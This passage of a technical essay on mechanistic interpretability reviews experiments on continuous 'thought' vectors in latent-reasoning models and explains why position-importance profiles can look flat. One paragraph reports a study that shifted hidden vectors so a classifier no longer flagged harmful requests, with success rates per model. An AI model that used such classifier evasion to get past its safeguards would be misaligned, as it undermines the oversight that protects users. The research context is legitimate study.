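Shen and colleagues decoded CODI's continuous thoughts into their highest-scoring tokens and often found intermediate results, separated by thoughts that seemed meaningless. On problems the model answered correctly, the decoded results matched the reference solution 97.1% of the time when there was one intermediate result and 75.0% when there were three. *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* (Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues) found a similar layout in a CODI model on three-step problems, with the two intermediate values in the third and fifth thoughts.

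Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested whether such patterns depend on continuous thoughts. They trained a control model on Coconut's schedule but used fixed learned tokens instead of feeding vectors back. Intermediate results were readable at these tokens more often than in CODI's thoughts, although the control solved far fewer arithmetic problems. In every model, the order of the thoughts also matched the order of the steps much less closely for later steps. A readable intermediate result is therefore weak evidence that a thought carried out a step.

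### Changing one thought at a time

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured how much the thought at each position affects the answer. They set one of six thoughts to zero and let the model recompute the later ones, using Coconut and CODI versions of three models with up to 4 billion parameters. On GSM8K, zeroing a single thought changed 10–20% of answers or more in several models. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. The effect varied by position, and in several cases it was largest for the middle thoughts.

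The continuous thoughts differ in influence, but they don't seem to form a simple chain in which each thought carries out one step and passes its result to the next. In such a chain, disturbing one thought should mainly affect the one after it. Li and colleagues found this pattern in written reasoning. In the continuous models, the effects often skipped ahead to later thoughts, and in Coconut they often went directly from an early thought to the last one.

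In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) used a task where every step is known. They trained small CODI models to start with one number, then repeatedly multiply by the next number, add one and keep the remainder after dividing by 50. For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate result is 13 and the answer is 16. The intermediate result could be read from all six continuous thoughts, while the last input reached the answer position directly.

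When Liang and Pan blocked the answer position from attending to the thoughts and their two markers, accuracy fell to 3.8%. Letting it attend to any one of the first four thoughts again restored most of the accuracy. Each of these four thoughts therefore holds a usable copy of the same result, and blocking only one of them would probably lower accuracy only slightly.

On problems with four or more steps, the model did not spread the intermediate results across its thoughts. Only the last one or two results were readable, even on problems with 31 steps, and varying the number of thoughts from 1 to 20 did not change this. Liang and Pan think the model can skip many of the early steps because some later steps erase information about their results. Multiplying by 10, for instance, leaves only five possible remainders after division by 50. When the divisor is a prime number such as 41, no step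 erases information. In that case, accuracy dropped on long problems and the late results were no longer readable.

### Removing all the thoughts

Aswal and colleagues trained GPT-2 small separately on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require following chains of statements such as "Every yumpus is a rempus". They then removed all the thoughts at test time.

| Model | ProsQA, with thoughts | ProsQA, without | GSM8K, with thoughts | GSM8K, without |
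|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Fixed learned tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut with mixed training stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

On ProsQA, Coconut and CODI didn't need their thoughts. This agrees with Hao and colleagues' own results, in which a model trained on Coconut's schedule but without thoughts scored 95.5%, compared with 97.0% for Coconut. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* also found that both kinds of model could give the same answers to logic questions without thoughts.

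On GSM8K the thoughts clearly mattered, although the drop in Coconut may overstate their contribution. Without them, Coconut scored 7.7%, well below the 16.5% that Hao and colleagues measured for a model trained to answer directly, so removing the thoughts probably also impaired the model in other ways. In the last row, accuracy unexpectedly rose. That model's training had continued to include examples from other stages, some with written steps, so without thoughts it may have written out its reasoning. Its 39.1% is close to the 41.9% of a model trained to write out its reasoning.

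Aswal and colleagues also gave the models a different question and restored the thoughts from the original one. On GSM8K, restoring a single thought did little to bring back the original answer, while restoring all six had a strong effect in both Coconut and CODI. This could happen whether the thoughts held different steps or copies of the same information, since five unrestored copies would still push the model towards the new question's answer.

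### Thoughts from the wrong question

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested Coconut with five thoughts in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They first tried to change the models' responses to harmful requests by shifting the vectors just enough that a simple classifier no longer recognised the request as malicious. Shifting the written steps worked 50.0% and 57.9% of the time in two Llama models, and about 12% of the time in Qwen 2.5 and Falcon 3. Shifting the continuous thoughts worked 5.0% and 0% of the time in the Llama models, 9.6% in Qwen and 0% in Falcon.

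They then swapped the reasoning between different MMLU questions.

| Model | Accuracy, own → swapped written steps | Accuracy, own → swapped thoughts | Answers changed by swapped steps | Answers changed by swapped thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 52.8% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 73.1% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 62.3% | 11.4% |
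| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 74.9% | 23.1% |

Swapping the thoughts changed 8–23% of answers, so they had some effect. But the changes helped about as often as they hurt, so the thoughts contained little that was useful for the particular question. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the thoughts work as placeholders.

The comparison with written steps is harsher on continuous thoughts than it looks, because a chain written for another question may state that question's answer, which the model can copy. The researchers also trained the models on ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles on which Coconut-style training succeeds without thoughts. That training put little pressure on the models to encode useful information about MMLU questions in their thoughts.

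In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion from models with up to 8 billion parameters. They averaged neighbouring thoughts and trained a linear map that predicted the vectors of the matching written steps well. They also argue that the early thoughts are "causal hubs".

Their interventions give only modest support for this. Removing all the thoughts changed 10.7% of answers, and removing all but the first changed 8.7%, so the first thought accounts for 2 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for an equal share among six thoughts. Small edits to an early thought changed up to 24.1% of answers, but the researchers used the right answer to choose the direction of these edits. The edits show that a thought can steer the model, but not that it normally does. Transplanting a whole sequence of thoughts from another question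 changed only 2.5% of answers, compared with 95.0% for a written chain.

### Are the improvements in the thoughts or the weights?

In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to choose chess moves using four continuous thoughts, then improved it with reinforcement learning that rewarded legal and strong moves. The table shows how often the model chose a legal move in 100 test positions before and after reinforcement learning.

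| What fills the four thought positions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% |
| One average vector, the same for every board | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of normal length | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing, with the positions removed | 44% | 57% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

The model still improved from 48% to 60% with random vectors in place of the thoughts. The improvement must therefore come from weight changes that work whatever the thoughts contain, as Kshirsagar argues. In a larger test of the final model, with 1,000 positions, removing the thoughts did small but statistically significant harm, while replacing their content still made no detectable difference.

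The result may not extend to harder reasoning. After its four thoughts, the model still wrote three of the five parts of its analysis in words, so it could also reason there. It found the best move only 9–10% of the time, about the rate expected from random legal moves. The reinforcement learning also adjusted the model only through the words it wrote after the thoughts, so the training could not directly make the thoughts more useful.

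Because replacing the thoughts with zeros caused a collapse, and Li and colleagues also used zeros, some of the unevenness in their profile could reflect where the model tolerates a strange input. However, zeroing one thought is much milder than zeroing all of them.

### When the image already contains the information

Some models that process images use continuous thoughts as intermediate pictures. Training makes these vectors more similar to those of a helper image, often an enlarged part of the original. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested four such systems (LVR, Monet, ILVR and LanteRn) by replacing the thoughts with vectors from part of an unrelated image, with zeros or with random noise, or by skipping them.

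On two tests of visual perception, every system stayed within 2 percentage points of its normal accuracy with at least one of these replacements, so the original thoughts weren't necessary for that accuracy. The choice of replacement still matters. On a third test, one version of Monet fell from 76% to 41% when zeros replaced its thoughts, but scored 78% when it skipped them. Supplying vectors from the correct helper image barely helped, so poor quality can't fully explain why the thoughts add so little.

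Viveiros and colleagues suspected that the models did not use the vectors because the same information was already in the input image. They retrained LanteRn on images with the relevant part hidden, so that only the helper image showed it. The model then scored 75% with vectors from the correct helper image and 59–61% with uninformative ones. On puzzles about rotating Tetris-like shapes, it scored 86% with the correct vectors but only 33% with vectors it generated itself, where guessing would give 25%. A model can therefore learn to depend on these positions when they add new information, but it may still fail to produce useful vectors for them.

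### How to read a flat profile

If replacing any one thought changes very few answers, the thoughts may hold copies of the same result, they may help only by providing extra positions, or the model may not use them. Tests on the whole set of thoughts can distinguish these explanations. The last row covers the case where each thought holds a separate step.

| What the thoughts do | Remove all | Use the same ordinary vectors for every question | Swap their order | Transplant all from another question |
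|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold copies of one result | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Little change | Answer moves towards the other question's |
| Provide extra positions | Accuracy falls | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Nothing | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Hold a separate step each | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy probably falls | Answer moves towards the other question's |

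*CALR* (2026) reports a clear example of the second row in a system called RoT. Removing or randomising RoT's thoughts cut accuracy from 43% to 1%, but accuracy was 42% with thoughts from other questions and 43% with constant ones. The model needed familiar vectors in those positions, but they didn't have to relate to the question. *Reasoning or Just Prompting?* (2026) compares thoughts of this kind to a soft prompt, a learned sequence of vectors that stays the same for every input.

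Even then, the positions may compute something specific to the question. The constant vector replaces only the input to the first layer, so the position can still attend to the question in later layers, as a filler token can. To test this, researchers would have to transplant the keys and values from every layer or block the thought positions from attending to the question.

Swapping the order of the continuous thoughts is the least decisive test. If accuracy falls, the model may depend on the order of the steps, or the unfamiliar arrangement may have disrupted it. If accuracy stays the same, the thoughts could still hold different steps that the model retrieves by content rather than position.

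A transplant is more informative when the two questions differ in a known way. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) creates pairs by changing one number in a question so that the answer changes. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) proposes controls for image models, such as copying a model's own vectors back in, using vectors from an unrelated image, and comparing selected positions with random ones.

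To look for separate steps, we could change two numbers in Janet's problem. If her ducks lay 18 eggs instead of 16 and each egg sells for $3 instead of $2, she has 11 eggs left and makes $33. We would transplant only the thoughts that seem to hold the 11 into the original problem, then let the model recompute the later ones. If those thoughts supply the number of eggs left and nothing else, the answer should change from $18 to $22 (11 eggs at $2 each), which is not the answer to either problem.

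## What would follow if every position mattered equally?

If every position mattered equally, a model's output would be about as sensitive to one position as to any other. We still wouldn't know how the model uses the positions, because very different computations can produce this flat profile, and so can some faulty measurements. A flat profile across continuous thoughts, for example, has several possible explanations.

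### High and low flat profiles

A profile can be flat because changing any position breaks the answer, or because changing any single position does almost nothing. The effective number of positions can't distinguish these cases, since it depends only on each position's share of the total effect. Three small problems illustrate the difference.

The parity of a row of bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. The row 10110 has three ones, so its parity is 1. Flipping any bit changes the number of ones by one, which always changes the parity. The profile across positions is therefore flat at 100% for rows of any length.

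The majority of 101 random bits is whichever value appears more often. Flipping a given bit changes the answer only if the other 100 bits are evenly split, and the probability of that is

$$P = \binom{100}{50}\,2^{-100} \approx 0.08$$

This profile is flat at about 8%. For a row of $n$ bits, *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) gives the approximation $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$.

In the last problem, a model stores a yes-or-no value at two positions and can read it from either. Removing either copy alone has no effect, so the profile is flat at zero, but removing both destroys the answer. In the table, "altering" a position means flipping a bit in the first two rows and removing a copy in the third.

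| Problem | Effect of altering one position | Effect of altering two | Chance of guessing the answer from one position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 101 bits | Answer always changes | Answer never changes | 50% |
| Majority of 101 bits | Answer changes 8% of the time | Answer changes 8% of the time | 54% |
| Value stored twice | No effect | Value is lost | 100% |

For parity, the answer depends on every bit, but a single bit gives no information about it. Each copy of the stored value is enough to recover it, so the model can do without either one. Probing single positions and ablating them can therefore give opposite results at every position in the row.

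Each bit's 8% effect on majority is an average over two kinds of input. On about 84% of random inputs, no single flip changes the answer. On the other 16%, the split is 51 to 50, and flipping any of the 51 bits on the winning side changes it. *The pivotal set of a Boolean function* (2024) calls the bits that can change the answer on a given input its pivotal set, and notes that the average size of this set equals the sum of the individual effects. For 101 bits, the average is about 8. For 10,001 bits, each bit's effect falls to 0.8%, which a noisy experiment could easily miss, but the average size of the pivotal set rises to about 80.

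The level of a flat profile also depends on the intervention. Replacing a bit with a random one leaves its value unchanged half the time, so the parity profile would drop to 50% and the majority profile to 4%.

### Why a profile comes out flat

A flat profile can have at least five causes, and each calls for a different test.

| Cause | Usual level | Test | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
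| The task needs every input | High, or low if each input contributes a little | Edit the text at each position and work out the right answer to the edited text | The model gives the new right answer |
| Several positions store the same information | Low | Remove positions in groups, or remove them all and restore one | The answer survives until the last copy goes, and one copy restores it |
| The intervention creates unnatural vectors | High | Use vectors from real prompts that carry the same relevant information | Most of the damage disappears |
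| The metric is saturated | High or low | Measure logits, and vary the strength of the intervention | Differences between positions appear |
| The special position moves between prompts | Low or moderate | Compute a profile for each prompt, or line up positions by role | Each prompt has a peak |

When a task depends equally on every input, we can learn little from a flat profile about how the model works. Any model that computes parity correctly must change its answer when any one bit is flipped, whether it keeps a running total or combines the bits in pairs. It therefore helps to compare the model's profile with that of the correct answers, since a match means the flatness comes from the task.

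Redundant storage is hard to detect because the usual definition of a cause doesn't fit it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would shatter it. A test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause, because the bottle still breaks. The same can happen inside a network if two components each push a third close to its maximum.

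Mueller notes that nobody had yet found a clear case of this in a large language model. Researchers had found backup components that take over when another component fails, but components that act together usually add to each other's effects, so each has a measurable effect. The small CODI models that keep the same intermediate result in four continuous thoughts come closer to the case of Suzy and Billy.

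Unnatural vectors tend to produce the opposite pattern. Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can disrupt a model. It can make the model process the prompt as a different prompt, or it can contradict the information at other positions so badly that later layers receive inputs unlike any in training. The second kind of damage could happen at almost any position, which would make the profile look uniformly high even if most positions held nothing important.

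A saturated metric can make positions look equally important when they aren't. Suppose the right answer's logit is 10 points ahead of the only alternative, and removing one position reduces the lead to 9, while removing another reduces it to 4. The second position matters six times as much, but the model still answers correctly in both cases, so a profile of accuracy loss is flat at zero. Even the probability of the right answer differs little, at 99.99% after the first removal and 98.2% after the second. If the original lead were 0.5, the same two reductions would both flip the answer, and the profile would be flat at 100%.

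### A flat sweep in a model of tables

In TabPFN-2.5, a transformer for tabular data, the profile went from a single peak to flat when only the amount of data to predict changed. The model receives labelled rows together with the rows to be predicted, and fills in the missing column in one pass. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, tested it on artificial tables in which the missing column was $y = ab + c$. They disturbed the input, then copied vectors from an undisturbed run back into the model at one position at a time.

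With one row to predict, copying the vector at the last of the 265 positions restored 100% of the original prediction, and no other position had more than a negligible effect. With 64 rows to predict, none of the 328 positions restored much of the prediction on its own.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that no single position has enough influence when the signal is averaged over 64 rows. The averaging alone could explain this result. Adding 63 rows lengthened the sequence by 63 positions, so each row to be predicted presumably has its own position. If that position fully determines the row's prediction, restoring it would repair one row in 64, or about 1.6%. The best position in the larger sweep was index 324, which is among the last 64.

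The metric may also have failed. Gupta and colleagues report that the larger run produced no valid recovery fractions because the average difference between the disturbed and undisturbed predictions was too small. That average can be small even when every row is badly wrong, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Measuring each row's prediction separately would avoid both problems. If each of the 64 rows then showed its own sharp peak, the flat profile would have come entirely from the averaging.

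### Testing groups of positions

When intervening on single positions has no effect, we have to intervene on several at once. In Qwen3-235B, for example, copying the vector at one filler token had almost no effect, but copying the whole row of filler tokens had a large one. The number of possible groups grows so quickly with the number of positions that it matters which groups we test first.

Suppose that ten of 20 positions hold copies of the same value. Removing positions one at a time doesn't reveal the copies, because the answer survives even when nine of the ten are gone. It is much easier to find them by removing all 20 positions and restoring each one alone. Each copy then brings back the answer by itself, so 20 tests find all ten. If the answer is instead the parity of a row of bits, restoring one bit of a missing row doesn't recover the answer, but flipping any single bit of an intact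 row changes it. Mueller therefore recommends both kinds of intervention, switching a component off where it is active and on where it isn't.

Both tests miss some arrangements. Suppose the answer needs two facts, and the model stores each of them twice, the first at positions A and A′ and the second at B and B′. Removing any one position changes nothing because the other copy remains, and restoring any one position changes nothing because the other fact is still missing. Only testing pairs reveals the structure. Removing A and A′ together destroys the answer, and restoring A and B together brings it back. Four positions form only six pairs, but the positions in a 1,000-token prompt form about 500,000. As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search, in which researchers build up a group one component at a time. This works badly here at first, because no single removal shows where to begin.

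An intervention that is too weak can also produce a null result that looks like evidence of a "global" computation. Gupta and colleagues also used 50-column tables where the answer was the square of the columns' sum. They added 3 to each of ten columns, then restored one block of columns at a time. Recovery was near zero for every block in all 18 layers. They attribute this to the need to add up all 50 columns before squaring.

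An exact calculation would respond to a partial repair. The ten changes raise the sum by 30, which raises its square by $30^2 = 900$ on average. If we undo one of them, the sum is 27 too high and its square is 729 too high on average, so the repair closes 19% of the gap. The need for a total can't by itself explain a recovery near zero. More likely, the recovery was this small because each patch replaced only the output of one attention step and left the altered numbers in the residual stream.

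### What happens to importance scores

Many explanations of a model's output give each token an importance score. We would like these scores to add up, so that the scores of any set of tokens predict the effect of deleting the set. This fails when tokens depend on each other. If an answer worth 1 point needs two tokens, deleting either costs 1 point, and deleting both also costs 1. The two scores $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ would each have to be 1 and would also have to sum to 1. Whatever scores we choose, the total error over the three deletions is

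$$|1-\alpha_1| + |1-\alpha_2| + |1-(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)| \;\ge\; 1$$

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for answers that depend on products of features. It calculates the smallest total error that scores for single features can achieve, and finds that this error grows roughly exponentially with the number of features. The number of possible deletions also grows exponentially, so the average error per deletion need not grow that fast. The paper proves that scores for suitable groups of features can bring the error to zero. In the example, one score of 1 for the pair predicts all three deletions correctly.

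Dividing credit fairly among tokens can still hide whether each one is necessary. The popular SHAP method adds tokens in every possible order and gives each one its average contribution. If two tokens are both necessary, whichever is added second completes the answer, so each gets half the credit. If they are copies of each other, whichever is added first supplies the answer, so each again gets half. The scores are identical, although deleting one token destroys the answer in the first case and has no effect in the second.

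*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that this weakness extends to a family of methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method. In these methods, the scores add up to the change in output from a baseline, and when features don't interact, each gets the score it would get alone. The paper proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, such scores don't guarantee that a user will do better than random guessing at certain tasks, such as finding out whether a model relies on a misleading feature.

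Ranking the tokens isn't safer. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) mainly covers models of tabular data with strongly correlated features, such as a borrower's income and debt-to-income ratio. Retraining a model with a different random seed can reverse the order of two such features up to half the time, and rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets surveyed. Averaging the scores of at least 25 models reduced reversals to below 1%, but the averaged scores treat equivalent features as tied.

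Such a tie is a flat profile, and it can mislead in the same way as an average over prompts. In the tree-based models that Caraker and colleagues analyse, whichever feature a model happens to use first gets more than its fair share of importance. One feature can therefore stand out clearly in each model even though none does in the average. The same could be true of transformers trained from different seeds, if each learned to store a fact mainly at one of two equally convenient positions.

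Individual scores keep their meaning when effects are additive, as they are for a model that outputs the sum of three numbers. A simple check is to delete some pairs of tokens and see whether the damage from each pair is close to the sum of the damage from deleting each token alone.

### Circuits with and without positions

If every position mattered equally, each connection would need only one score, which would seem to justify circuits that ignore positions. Such circuits can also work well when some positions matter much more than others. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested models on a copying task, in which a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" should continue with "D". In Pythia-410M, circuits with about 4% of the model's connections kept 97.5% of its accuracy, although the last position accounted for most of the estimated importance. Leaving a connection on at positions where it isn't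 needed usually does little harm, because the model's attention determines where information goes.

Ignoring positions still hides some structure. When the researchers scored the connections separately at each position, 7% to 13% of the total importance cancelled when they added the positive and negative scores. They also compared circuits for common and rare tokens. Circuits that shared a connection used it at slightly different positions. The share of the connection's importance that shifted was one or two percentage points larger than between repeated runs on the same kind of token. This difference was statistically clear, but nobody tested whether it affects the model's behaviour.

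Haklay and colleagues tested more directly whether a model depends on all positions equally. Using a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name, they ranked the connections in GPT-2 small by their total effect over all positions, then by their largest effect at any one position. If each connection had the same effect at every position, the two rankings would be the same. But 17.5% of the top 1% of connections differed, compared with 3.6% between rankings made by the same method on different samples. The positions are therefore not interchangeable, at least on this task.

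Their position-aware method scores each connection at each position. For attention, it separately tests the key and value a head reads from an earlier position and the query at the position that reads them. Prompts of different lengths don't line up token by token, so the researchers divide each prompt into labelled spans with the same roles in every example, and call this division a schema.

The choice of spans can affect the result. One task was to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17__" with a later year. A language model prompted to write a schema put all four digits of the starting year into one span. When the prompt also showed which tokens the tested model was most sensitive to, the language model separated the first two digits from the last two, as a human designer had done. The split makes sense because the century is already given, so only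 the "41" limits the answer. Among small circuits, those based on the coarser schema reproduced the tested model's behaviour less well.

Position-aware circuits needed far fewer connections on the other tasks too, including one about gender bias in Llama-3-8B. Some of that reduction comes from how connections are counted, because a circuit without positions has to include each connection at every position. The method requires every prompt to have the same spans in the same order, which is realistic for test sentences built from a template but not for most ordinary text.

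### Structure that a flat profile can miss

Even if every position mattered equally, the computation could still be highly organised. A model might find the parity of a row of bits by storing at each position the parity of the bits so far. Flipping any bit would change the answer, so the profile would be flat at the input. By a later layer, the last position would hold the complete result and changing the vectors at earlier positions would no longer affect the answer, so the profile at that layer would have a single peak.

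Attention heads can differ in importance too. In the tables where no single block of columns restored TabPFN's predictions, disabling one head in layer 16 changed the predictions by 0.074 standard deviations. Each layer has three heads, and disabling a head at either of the other two indices never changed the predictions by more than 0.035 in any layer. These effects are small, but they show differences that the sweep over blocks did not.

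*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Each head writes to certain directions in the residual stream and reads from others. Using only the model's weights, Wang measured how well these directions match for every pair of heads that could communicate. Between 70% and 89% of the pairs matched either much better or much worse than chance would predict, and the heads formed groups. Disabling one group reduced the model's ability to copy from earlier text by 94.7%.

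Wang also used these measurements to find two directions in the residual stream that appeared important for the same kind of copying. Deleting them removed 82–96% of the ability in six models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. The stream has at least 768 dimensions in each of these models, so this copying depends heavily on a tiny part of it. The analysis does not depend on which positions a prompt uses.

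An output profile can also miss effects that occur inside the model but don't reach the answer. In Mueller's example, a hiker ducks to avoid a falling boulder. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, one position could change the vector at another, and that vector could be essential to the answer, yet removing the first position might not change the answer.

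### Are positions good units of explanation?

In a standard transformer, only attention moves information between positions, so researchers can block or replace information at a known point. A claim such as "the last position collects the three numbers in layers 15 and 16" is precise enough for an experiment to disprove. The same head can also do different things at different positions, so a description that combines them may not explain why a model succeeds on one prompt and fails on another.

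Haklay and colleagues go further and argue that ignoring positions makes no sense even in principle. They cite a theoretical result that transformers can solve more problems when they generate more steps before answering. This result is a good reason to think the number of positions matters, but interchangeable positions could provide the same benefit. Their measurements of GPT-2 are better evidence for distinct roles.

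The main argument against using positions to explain a transformer's computation is that they depend on incidental details of the wording and the tokenizer. To compare prompts, researchers have to label positions by role, and the role then explains most of the result, while the position only shows where to look. A head or a direction, in contrast, keeps the same weights in every text. Even a correct claim about a position is incomplete, because its vector holds many kinds of information at once and usually only some of them affect the answer.

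I would therefore treat positions as addresses, and expect an explanation to also include what is stored there and which heads read it. To test whether the address is worth including, we can compare the effect of a chosen group of positions with that of random groups of the same size on a given type of prompt. In the experiment on DeepSeek V3's filler tokens, 12 chosen positions had far more effect than the other 41, so knowing which ones they were helped to predict the answer. In the parity problem, flipping an odd number of bits changes the answer, while flipping an even number does not. Every position there is essential, but we can predict whether the answer changes from the number of bits flipped, without knowing which ones they were.
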